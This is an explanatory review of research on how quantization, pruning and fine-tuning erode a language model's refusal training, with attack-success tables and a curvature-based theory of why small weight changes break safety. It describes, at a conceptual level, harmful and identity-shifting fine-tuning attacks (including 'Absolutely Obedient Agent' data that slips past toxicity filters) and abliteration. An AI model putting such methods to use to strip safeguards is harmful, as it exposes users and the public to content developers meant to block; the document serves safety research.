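# Do compression and fine-tuning break a language model's safety training in the same way?

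## What are compression, fine-tuning and safety training?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, including harmful material. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Other people often change the model again afterward. Some compress it so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Others fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purposes. Either change can leave a model answering harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when nobody intended it. It is less clear whether both changes cause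 this loss in the same way.

### How a model learns to refuse

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair each request with a good reply and adjust the model's weights to make that reply more probable. For a harmful request, the good reply is a refusal. Many developers then add preference training, which pairs each request with a chosen reply and a rejected one, and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that score well.

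*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference step for Index-1.9B, a small model from the video company Bilibili. For unsafe requests the chosen reply was a refusal, and the team compared refusals written by people with refusals written by the model itself. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. The team therefore trained on refusals it had prompted the model to write. Since the model could already write refusals, it had to learn when to give them.

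Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe safety training as a routing problem in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In their account, a model learns representations of harmful content in pretraining, and safety training keeps these but connects them to a refusal instead of an answer. If so, the model still has the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and a later change to the weights can undo the safety training just by disturbing that connection.

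Olmo 3 is a family of open models with published checkpoints from each training stage, and comparing them shows roughly how much safety training achieves. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. A judge model rated 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of post-training for the ordinary chat version. Most of the base model's answers were rated safe even though it had not yet gone through safety training. So a model that merely lost its safety training would not necessarily answer every harmful request, and an unsafe rate near 100% suggests that something else has also made the model more likely to comply.

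Developers now also train for more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes older refusal training as teaching a model either to comply fully or to decline outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score as the reward. A GPT-5 reply may therefore give general guidance but leave out the dangerous detail. Counting refusals would misjudge such a reply, but it works tolerably well for the refusal-trained open models used in most research on compression and fine-tuning.

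### Measuring safety and ability

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and a judge labels each reply:

ASR = (harmful requests that receive an unsafe reply) ÷ (all harmful requests in the test)

Some papers report the complement. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, gives refusal accuracy, which equals 1 − ASR.

The results of a safety test depend partly on how replies are judged. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "i cannot", "illegal" or "as an ai". This takes little computation, but it would also count a reply that calls an act illegal and then explains how to do it. Other researchers use a moderation tool, a trained classifier or a second language model. Latif and colleagues used several evaluators and warn that absolute rates from different ones are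 not interchangeable. Heavy compression can also reduce a model's output to gibberish. A keyword test counts gibberish as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase, while a moderation tool may well find nothing harmful in it.

Fine-tuning papers often report a harmful score instead, and the term has two meanings. In the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the score is based on a moderation model that classifies each output as harmful or not. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. They tested 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, and reported the average grade and the share of replies graded 5, which they call the harmfulness rate. A model that agrees to everything but gives vague answers could have a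 very high ASR and a modest average grade.

Compression allows a more direct measure, because the original model is available for comparison. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) take only the requests that the original model refused and compute the share that the compressed model answers, which they call ConditionalFlip. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and after compression it answers 9 of those 90. ConditionalFlip is then 10%. If the compressed model also refused some of the 10 requests that the original answered, the ASR would rise by less than 9 points, but ConditionalFlip would still be 10%.

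All of these numbers describe behavior. Refusal rates cannot distinguish between two explanations that Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give for a drop in refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. The model's internal states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may still do so and the model refuses less anyway.

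Perplexity and task accuracy measure a model's general ability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Task accuracy is the share of correct answers on tests of knowledge or reasoning. Neither measure involves harmful requests, and a model can predict encyclopedia text almost as well as before while answering a request it once refused.

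### Quantization and pruning

Developers commonly release weights in a 16-bit format. Quantization replaces those values with the nearest points on a coarser grid, which take fewer bits to store. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the operation as

Q(x) = s × round((x − z) ÷ s) + z

where s is the step between neighboring grid points and z is an offset. Take a step of 0.02 and an offset of zero. A weight of 0.101 lies 5.05 steps from zero, rounding gives 5, and the weight becomes 0.10. It has moved by 0.001. A weight of 0.109 also lands on 0.10 and moves by 0.009. Inside the range of the grid, no weight can move by more than half a step, which is 0.01 here.

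Quantizers share one step across a group of, say, 32 or 128 weights, because storing a separate step for every weight would save no memory. On a symmetric 4-bit grid, the step is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7, so a largest weight of 0.14 gives the step of 0.02 used above. If the group also contains a single weight of 1.4, the step grows to 0.2, the weight of 0.101 rounds to 0.2, and a weight of 0.09 rounds to zero. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) identifies outliers like this one as the main obstacle to 4-bit precision. Many recent methods therefore transform a layer's weights and inputs before rounding. The transform spreads the outliers over many values without itself changing the layer's output.

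Engineers can quantize a model's activations and key-value (KV) cache as well as its weights. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes as it processes text. The KV cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each layer. The model uses these vectors to produce each new token, and storing them avoids computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and can eventually take up more memory than the weights. Rounding it doesn't change the weights, but it adds errors to the model's record of the text so far. The model reuses that record at every step, so the errors may accumulate, as *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) notes.

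A shorthand gives the number of bits for each part. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, W4A4 means 4 bits for both, and W4A4KV4 adds a 4-bit key-value cache. *ReQAT* (2026) lists all three among common deployment settings.

Most quantization takes place after training has finished, and engineers call this post-training quantization (PTQ). Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training, so that the weights can adapt to it. *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025) explains the dominance of PTQ by the difficulty of scaling QAT to large models. Three names come up constantly in the PTQ literature:

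- GPTQ works through the network layer by layer. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and looks for quantized weights whose output has the smallest squared error against the original layer, as *GPTQ* (2022) sets out.
- AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, uses the size of the activations to find the weights that matter most to the output, and rescales those before rounding so that they lose less precision.
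- GGUF is a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Its levels have names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the digit gives the approximate number of bits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compares this ladder with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions of the same models.

Compression and training can overlap. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assessed four quantization methods, and three of them (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) include some fine-tuning. A safety loss after one of those three could come from the rounding, the training or both. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI post-trained these open models with most of the weights already in a format of 4.25 bits per parameter, so the 4-bit weights are part of the original models rather than a later change.

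Pruning, the other main form of compression, sets weights to zero. A weight of 0.101 therefore changes by 0.101, whereas quantization would change it by only a fraction of a grid step. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, usually those with the smallest absolute value or the smallest product of weight and typical input. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which makes the model easier to speed up on ordinary hardware but tends to reduce its ability more. An intermediate method sets two weights in every block of four to zero, because some chips can skip the zeros efficiently. As with quantization, the selection rule is normally based on weight size or the effect on ordinary text.

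### Fine-tuning and its data

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, written θ, and looks for a change Δθ that makes a set of target replies more probable. Qi and colleagues write it as minimizing

Σ −log p(target reply | prompt; θ + Δθ)

over the examples in the dataset. The training program computes the gradient of this loss, meaning the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this for a few steps or for many thousands.

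Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The product BA can still alter every entry of W, but each row of BA must be a combination of the same eight rows.

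Safety researchers sort fine-tuning data into three kinds, largely following the experiments of Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Harmful data pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. Qi and colleagues used sets of 10 to 100 such examples. For identity-shifting data, they wrote 10 conversations with no toxic content, in which the model takes the name AOA, for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and either affirms this identity or carries out a harmless instruction after an eager opening phrase. Benign data is ordinary training material, such as the public instruction-and-answer collections Alpaca and Dolly, with no harmful content and typically no refusals. All three kinds weakened refusals in their tests, though benign data did so the least.

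In practice, a fine-tuning dataset can contain more than one kind of example. Companies such as OpenAI have let customers upload a dataset and fine-tuned a model on it for them. Huang and colleagues describe the risk in terms of p, the share of harmful examples in the upload, with benign fine-tuning as the case p = 0. Chen and colleagues used the same three categories to study compression, giving harmful, indirectly harmful or benign examples to the quantization methods that train on data.

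### Two ways of perturbing one model

Compression and fine-tuning both replace the weights θ with θ + Δθ, so both are perturbations of the same trained model. For quantization, Δθ is the rounding error, Q(θ) − θ. For pruning it is −θ at each weight removed and zero elsewhere. For fine-tuning it is the sum of all the training steps. Quantizing the activations or the cache changes no weights, but it fits the same scheme one level up. If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W, then errors in the two change its output by

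X·ΔW + ΔX·W + ΔX·ΔW

For a single layer with unchanged inputs, fine-tuning and weight-only quantization both reduce to X·ΔW.

Fine-tuning and compression differ in what determines the changes to the weights. In fine-tuning, the gradient moves thousands of weights together in a way that makes the target replies more likely. With harmful data, those replies are the opposite of refusals. Plain rounding moves each weight to its nearest grid point without regard to the model's behavior. Methods such as GPTQ coordinate the rounding errors to keep each layer's output close to the original. Wee and colleagues object that this goal is incomplete because it measures how closely the outputs match and contains no term for refusal. Their own experiments used 128 calibration samples from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and an error that barely affects such text may still affect the reply to a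 harmful request. The loss in benign fine-tuning has no term for refusal either, but fine-tuning is meant to change the model's outputs, while compression is meant to preserve them.

Chen and colleagues assume that quantization changes the weights more than slight fine-tuning does. Even if that is generally true, quantization is not necessarily more dangerous, because a small coordinated change could harm refusals more than a large scattered one. The harm depends on how sharply refusal responds as the weights move in each direction (its curvature).

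Do rounding errors and training steps damage safety training through the same weights, layers and internal signals? And does a defense against one also protect a model against the other? A shared weak point would make such transfer plausible but wouldn't guarantee it, because a defense can work by limiting only one kind of change. For example, keeping training steps small does nothing about rounding errors.

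## How much safety does each one remove?

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals in a few dozen training steps, even when the data is harmless. Compression is less predictable. At 8 bits, most models refuse about as often as before. At 4 bits, some are unaffected and others lose more than half their refusals. An exact comparison is hard because most researchers have measured only one of the two, each with their own models, test requests and judge.

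### Losses from fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. The attack needed no unusual training settings, because the service let customers choose only the number of passes over the data. Llama-2-7b-Chat also lost most of its safety training after at most 100 harmful examples, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples for that training. The 10 identity-shifting examples had a similar effect, and a filter for toxic content would not detect them. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why even benign data weakens refusals: the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

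Guo and colleagues measured the benign case in more detail. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave copies of each extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples changes the weights only 25 times, because it makes five passes over the data with 20 examples per step. They tested safety with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives the ASR in percent.

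| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 256 extra | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 extra | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 extra | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
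| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The extra safety training brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to zero but gave little protection against full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1 with 256 extra safety examples ended up worse than the original model. A low ASR before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the ASR afterward.

Changing the data or the type of safety training made little difference. With 100 examples from Dolly instead of Alpaca, the ASR reached 65% to 80%. A Llama-3.1 model that had learned to refuse through DPO went from an ASR of zero to 67%. Guo and colleagues also tried safer data, choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of a harmful dataset. This helped, but Llama-3.1 still had an ASR of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples.

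General ability fell much less than refusals did, though the loss was not always small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 lost 3 to 5 points after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and Llama-3.1 lost 14 to 16. After 5,000 examples, Llama-3.1 scored only 28% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its ASR at that point was measured on a badly damaged model. The learning rate was also fairly aggressive, at two and a half times the one Guo and colleagues used for their own safety training. Qwen2.5 after 100 examples is the clearest case of a model losing most of its refusals while keeping most of its ability.

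In these tests, training on 100 harmless examples broke refusals only with full fine-tuning. LoRA training on 100 examples slightly lowered the ASR of both original models and barely changed their MMLU scores, so someone who trains a small LoRA on similar data may lose little or no safety. With more data, LoRA removed more safety, especially in Llama-3.1.

### Losses from compression

After compressing a model, engineers may check that its output is still good and assume that it is still safe. Kadadekar tested this assumption on 51 pairs of model and format, which covered six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each in a baseline version and several compressed ones. Of the 45 compressed versions, 34 came from the GGUF ladder, five from AWQ and six from GPTQ. One quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to judge how close an output is in meaning to a reference text.

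Ten compressed versions roughly kept their quality but refused far less often. Quality was no more than 2 points below the baseline in nine of them and slightly more than 2 points below in the tenth. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
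| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

An engineer who looked only at quality would probably have approved all ten. The engineer couldn't have corrected for this with a formula, because when Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others in every pairing. Four kinds of internal measurement also failed to identify the dangerous versions.

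The higher GGUF levels did little harm. The largest change in refusal rate, as labelled by a judge model, was 2.6 points at Q8_0, though only four models had a version at that level. It was 2.7 points at both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, 8.2 at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K. The largest change was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ.

Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all use about 4 bits per weight, so the number of bits cannot explain such a gap. The rounding method may explain it, but Kadadekar also ran the GGUF models in different software from the others, and part of the gap might come from differences in how the programs present a request to the model. The effect also depends on the model. Nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions failed Kadadekar's overall check, including two of Qwen2.5-1.5B that lost both quality and refusals. The only ones to pass were apparently the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

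*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller losses with other methods. The researchers compared five quantized versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,067 questions they had chosen for their difficulty. The original Llama answered 93.1% of them safely. Its 4-bit versions scored between 84.4% and 93.3%, depending on the method, and its 2-bit versions scored 84.3% and 89.0%. The original Mistral scored 84.8%, and its worst 2-bit version scored 70.1%.

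For comparison, Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" Llama, which someone had deliberately modified to remove its ability to refuse. It answered 63.3% of the questions safely, 30 percentage points less than the original. The worst quantized Llama lost 9 points.

Their results also make it hard to recommend one method for every model. QUIK, which leaves the most influential parts of the weights unrounded, preserved Llama's safety completely at 4 bits but was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral, with a loss of 8.4 points. With AWQ, Llama lost 3.6 points and Mistral only 1.7. A 2-bit version of Llama made with AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from a learned codebook, was safer than a 4-bit version made with QuIP#. Kharinaev and colleagues describe Mistral as unaligned, so its losses may reflect general damage more than the loss of any safety training.

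General damage could also explain part of the loss in other models. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with two 4-bit versions and an 8-bit one. The plain 4-bit version answered 19.0% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 14.7% at 16 bits. Its success rate on ordinary requests from real users, taken from the WildChat collection, fell from 66.0% to 57.7%. Compression therefore hurt this model more on everyday tasks than on refusals. Its safety losses were also uneven, since the share of deception requests it agreed to rose by 11 percentage points. The other 4-bit version, made with AWQ, answered slightly fewer harmful requests than the 16-bit model.

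Some of these differences could be noise. Agnihotri and colleagues used 300 requests per test and did not repeat the runs. The 4.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench comes from 13 extra answers, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 3 points. The 8.3-point fall on WildChat is a little over twice its standard error. These results are a reason to measure ordinary performance on the same scale before calling a loss specific to safety, but they do not show that compression leaves refusals intact.

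### Incoherent replies and disagreeing judges

Gibberish can inflate the ASR even when the judge is a language model. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to become much less safe in the plain 4-bit format, as the share of SORRY-Bench requests that it answered rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. Agnihotri and colleagues counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.

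These two shares, 77.6% and 42%, add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of all replies must have been both incoherent and, according to the judge, compliant. That is nearly as large as the entire 20.9-point rise in compliance. The model's score on a programming test also fell from 41% to 9%. Much of the apparent loss of safety may just reflect that the model no longer writes sensible text.

Kharinaev and colleagues avoided this problem by asking five linguists to sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and erroneous (gibberish or repetition). For a Llama model compressed to 2 bits with QuIP#, the safe share fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, while the unsafe share rose by 6.1 percentage points and the erroneous share by 5.6. Counting every reply that was not safe as a safety failure would have nearly doubled the measured loss.

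For one 4-bit Mistral model in Kadadekar's data, the refusal rates from a keyword test and a judge model differed by 65 points. Two judge models usually agree much better. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same label as the main judge to 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and Kadadekar reports that all ten versions classed as dangerous stayed in that group under its labels. The sizes of the losses are less certain. By the main judge's labels, no Q3_K_S model lost more than 8.2 points, but the table above gives a loss of 13.6 points for one of them.

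The rate measured before compression can also differ between judge models. The uncompressed Qwen3-4B answered 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests according to one judge, and 35.9% of a somewhat different selection according to another. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised the rate by 4.3 points under the first judge and 8.2 points under the second.

The choice of test requests can matter just as much. Guo and colleagues found that the original models answered 6% to 7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, but an original model answered about 55% of those in StrongREJECT. Extra safety training reduced the StrongREJECT figure to about 10%, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised it back to 53%. The damage from fine-tuning therefore appears on both tests, but the final StrongREJECT figure alone would not reveal it, because 53% is close to the model's rate before the extra training.

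A model's ability to pick the safe answer to a multiple-choice question is separate from its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The abliterated Llama scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, the same as the original, although it had lost much of its tendency to refuse. A 2-bit version scored 54.7%, although it gave far more safe answers to open questions than the abliterated model did.

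### Studies that measured both

A few researchers have tested compression and fine-tuning on related models using the same procedure. *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 50 harmful requests repeatedly until the target model complied or the attempts ran out. Even the original Llama models had an ASR of 48% to 64% under this attack, so the paper's figures are not comparable with those for plain requests.

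Fine-tuning sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) of most models. The ASR rose from 62% to 100% for all three general-purpose descendants of Llama-3-8B, but only to 68% for one trained to write database queries. Both descendants of Llama-3.1-8B also reached 100%. Quantization to 2 bits was nearly as harmful, raising the ASR of three Llama models to between 86% and 96%. At 4 and 8 bits, the ASR fell for two of the three. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 64% to 42% at 4 bits and 38% at 8 bits. The ASR of Llama-2-7B rose slightly at 4 bits and by 12 points at 8 bits.

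The results don't show that moderate quantization makes models safer. Each of the 50 requests is worth 2 points, and 8-bit rounding changes the weights so little that swings of 12 to 26 points in either direction look more like noise or differences in software. Kumar and colleagues also downloaded the fine-tuned models ready-made, so they did not control the training data. They compared CodeLlama with the chat version of Llama-2, but their own list traces it to the base model, which had no safety training to lose. They also work for a company that sells filters for harmful requests. Their study supports the conclusion that 2-bit quantization and many real cases of fine-tuning remove a lot of safety, but the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable.

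Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Before any change, Llama answered 0.3% of harmful requests and Gemma 9.2%. They tested 4-bit AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, with an attack that varies how the model picks its words. With matching attack settings, AWQ raised Llama's ASR by 5 to 17 percentage points and Gemma's by 6 to 8. Their headline ASR for Llama after AWQ is 42.4%, but comparing that with 0.3% greatly overstates the loss of safety, because the original Llama already had an ASR of 18% to 30% under the same attack, depending on the settings.

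The data mattered a great deal for the other three methods, which include training. AQLM adjusts its compressed weights on a dataset, LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights, and QLoRA trains a LoRA on top of a quantized model. The table gives the ASR in percent for Llama at 4 bits and for a version fine-tuned at full precision.

| Version | Benign data | 10 identity-shifting examples | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
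|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | not reported | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 95.7 |

With 10 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the quantized versions of Llama were 21 to 35 points less safe than the full-precision one. With 100, the gap shrank to 2 to 15 points, and one quantized version of Gemma was slightly safer than the full-precision one. Harmful data thus accounts for most of the loss of safety, and quantization seems to add most when there is little of it.

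The control is not ideal. The full-precision row lists the same quality scores as the model before fine-tuning, so at least those scores do not describe the fine-tuned model. The identity-shifting results are also hard to compare with the other columns because their test tells the model to be absolutely obedient.

There is no full-precision control for benign data, but the training probably did much of the damage. Llama's ASR with QLoRA was already 41.7% at 8 bits, and going from 8 bits to 4 raised ASR by less than 2 points with each of the three methods. If rounding were the main cause, halving the number of bits should have raised it more. Rounding clearly mattered below 4 bits, where ASR at 2 bits reached 82.0% with QLoRA and 37% and 40% with the other two methods.

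### Size, reliability and the choice of model

Harmful fine-tuning probably removes far more safety than 4-bit quantization of the same model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples raised the attack success rate by about 50 points, while AWQ quantization raised it by 5 to 17. Full fine-tuning on benign data removes an amount of safety closer to that of harmful fine-tuning, at least with the settings that Guo and colleagues used. A short LoRA run on benign data can do less damage than a bad 4-bit format. The largest losses from compression, 62 and 68 points in Llama-3.2-1B, are as large as many from fine-tuning, but they come from one small model and one author.

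Fine-tuning also weakens safety more consistently than compression does. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned six starting models on 100 benign examples, and the ASR rose by more than 50 points in each. The effect of 4-bit compression depends on the method, the model and the combination of the two. Compression to 8 bits probably changes little and compression to 2 bits probably does serious damage, though Chen and colleagues found larger losses at 8 bits than Kadadekar did.

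Qwen2.5-7B apparently passed Kadadekar's check after 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, yet Guo and colleagues raised its ASR by 56 points by fine-tuning it on 100 benign examples. Llama-3.1-8B kept its safety under 4-bit QUIK but lost it after 25 training steps. If both changes exploited the same weakness, we might expect the same models to be fragile under both, so the two changes may damage different parts of the model. They may also damage the same part, with rounding too weak or too scattered to do much harm there. We can't tell which from refusal rates alone.

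## Why can a small change to the weights cost so much safety?

Twenty-five training steps change each of a model's weights only slightly, and so does rounding to 4 bits. Whether the model still refuses depends on the direction of these changes as well as their size. A formula that covers both kinds of change gives a good reason why fine-tuning can do so much damage, but it doesn't explain why compression would harm refusals more than general ability.

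### The cost of a small change

Let Δ be the list of changes to the weights of a safety-trained model. Guo and colleagues define the safety loss by comparing how the original and the changed model reply to harmful requests. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every possible reply the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For small changes,

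safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix. In a model with n weights, it is an n-by-n table whose entries measure how strongly the reply probabilities respond to each weight and each pair of weights. Δᵀ is Δ written as a row, so the whole product is a single number.

The KL divergence is zero at the original weights and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. How much a small change to the weights increases it therefore depends on how sharply it curves upward around that point. The formula ignores terms that grow with the cube of the change, so it becomes unreliable for large changes.

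F has n perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each has a curvature λ, called its eigenvalue, and moving a distance a along it reduces safety by ½λa². If λ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 reduces safety by 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second.

This formula gives the same loss for Δ and −Δ. The loss therefore measures how far the model has moved from its original replies, whether toward compliance or toward differently worded refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) rises only if the model complies more, so the two measures need not rise together.

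### Random and aimed changes

The size of a change is its norm η, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, work out what a change of norm η costs on average if its direction is random. Its squared length η² then spreads evenly over the n eigenvectors, so each receives η²/n and contributes ½λη²/n to the loss. Adding these up gives

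expected loss ≈ η²Tr(F) ÷ 2n

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, or the total curvature.

If refusals depend on only d directions, each with curvature λ, the total curvature is dλ, so a random change of norm η reduces safety by η²dλ ÷ 2n. A change of the same norm that lies entirely within those directions reduces safety by ½λη², which is n/d times as much. For a billion weights and 10 sensitive directions, that ratio is 100 million. Since the damage grows with the square of the norm, the random change would need about 10,000 times the norm to do equal damage.

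A training update can do more harm than rounding even if very little of it lies along the sensitive directions. Suppose rounding moves the weights five times as far as a short fine-tuning run, in a random direction. By chance, about 0.01% of the rounding change's length would lie along the sensitive directions, so the training update would do equal damage with just 0.05% of its length there.

In the random-change formula, the average damage depends on the total curvature but not on the number of directions that share it. Ten directions with a curvature of 100 each and 1,000 directions with a curvature of 1 each both add up to 1,000, so a random change does the same damage on average in either case. Researchers often point out that safety depends on few directions, which makes refusals vulnerable to an aimed change but does not by itself explain why compression would damage safety most. This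 is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. For compression to damage safety most, refusals must have more total curvature than general ability, they must fail after a smaller disturbance, or the rounding errors must favor the sensitive directions instead of being random.

Springer and colleagues use random changes to the weights as a baseline for fine-tuning. If training on harmless data moved the weights in a random direction, it should almost never break refusals, yet it often does. Harmful data breaks refusals because the gradient pushes directly against refusing, but that doesn't explain why harmless data breaks them too.

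### How harmless training could drift into sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can start in a safe direction and then bend toward a dangerous one. Their theory requires three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of the safety curvature lies in a small number of directions.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first training step is almost at right angles to those directions, so a check at the start would find little danger.
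- **Curvature coupling:** as training moves the weights, the gradient itself turns toward the sensitive directions. A number γ measures how strongly it turns.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Refusals depend only on y, and fine-tuning minimizes the loss −x − xy, starting with both weights at zero. At that point, changing y doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, so the first step increases only x. But once x is positive, increasing y also reduces the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss, ½λy², is about λt⁴/8. Doubling the training time makes y about four times as large and the safety loss about 16 times as large.

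For a full model, the weights after a short time have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g

where g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. By the second condition, the first term barely touches the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term enters them at a rate proportional to t². The safety formula squares that distance, so the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. On this account a model can appear unharmed for a while and then lose its refusals quickly, although the underlying growth is smooth. If the gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage begins at once and grows with t².

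Springer and colleagues call this damage structurally inevitable, but that is true only if the three conditions hold. They assume the coupling and do not show that ordinary datasets produce it. They also assume smooth functions and training in infinitely small steps. In the main version of the theory, they assume that the original model gives ideal replies with exactly the right probabilities, though they relax this requirement in an appendix.

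The proof also has a gap. The safety formula ignores terms of order Δ³, and the total movement grows with t, so the ignored terms can be of order t³. For short training times, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so these terms could outweigh the effect that the proof is meant to establish. The fourth-power law is plausible, but proving it requires showing that the ignored terms are small.

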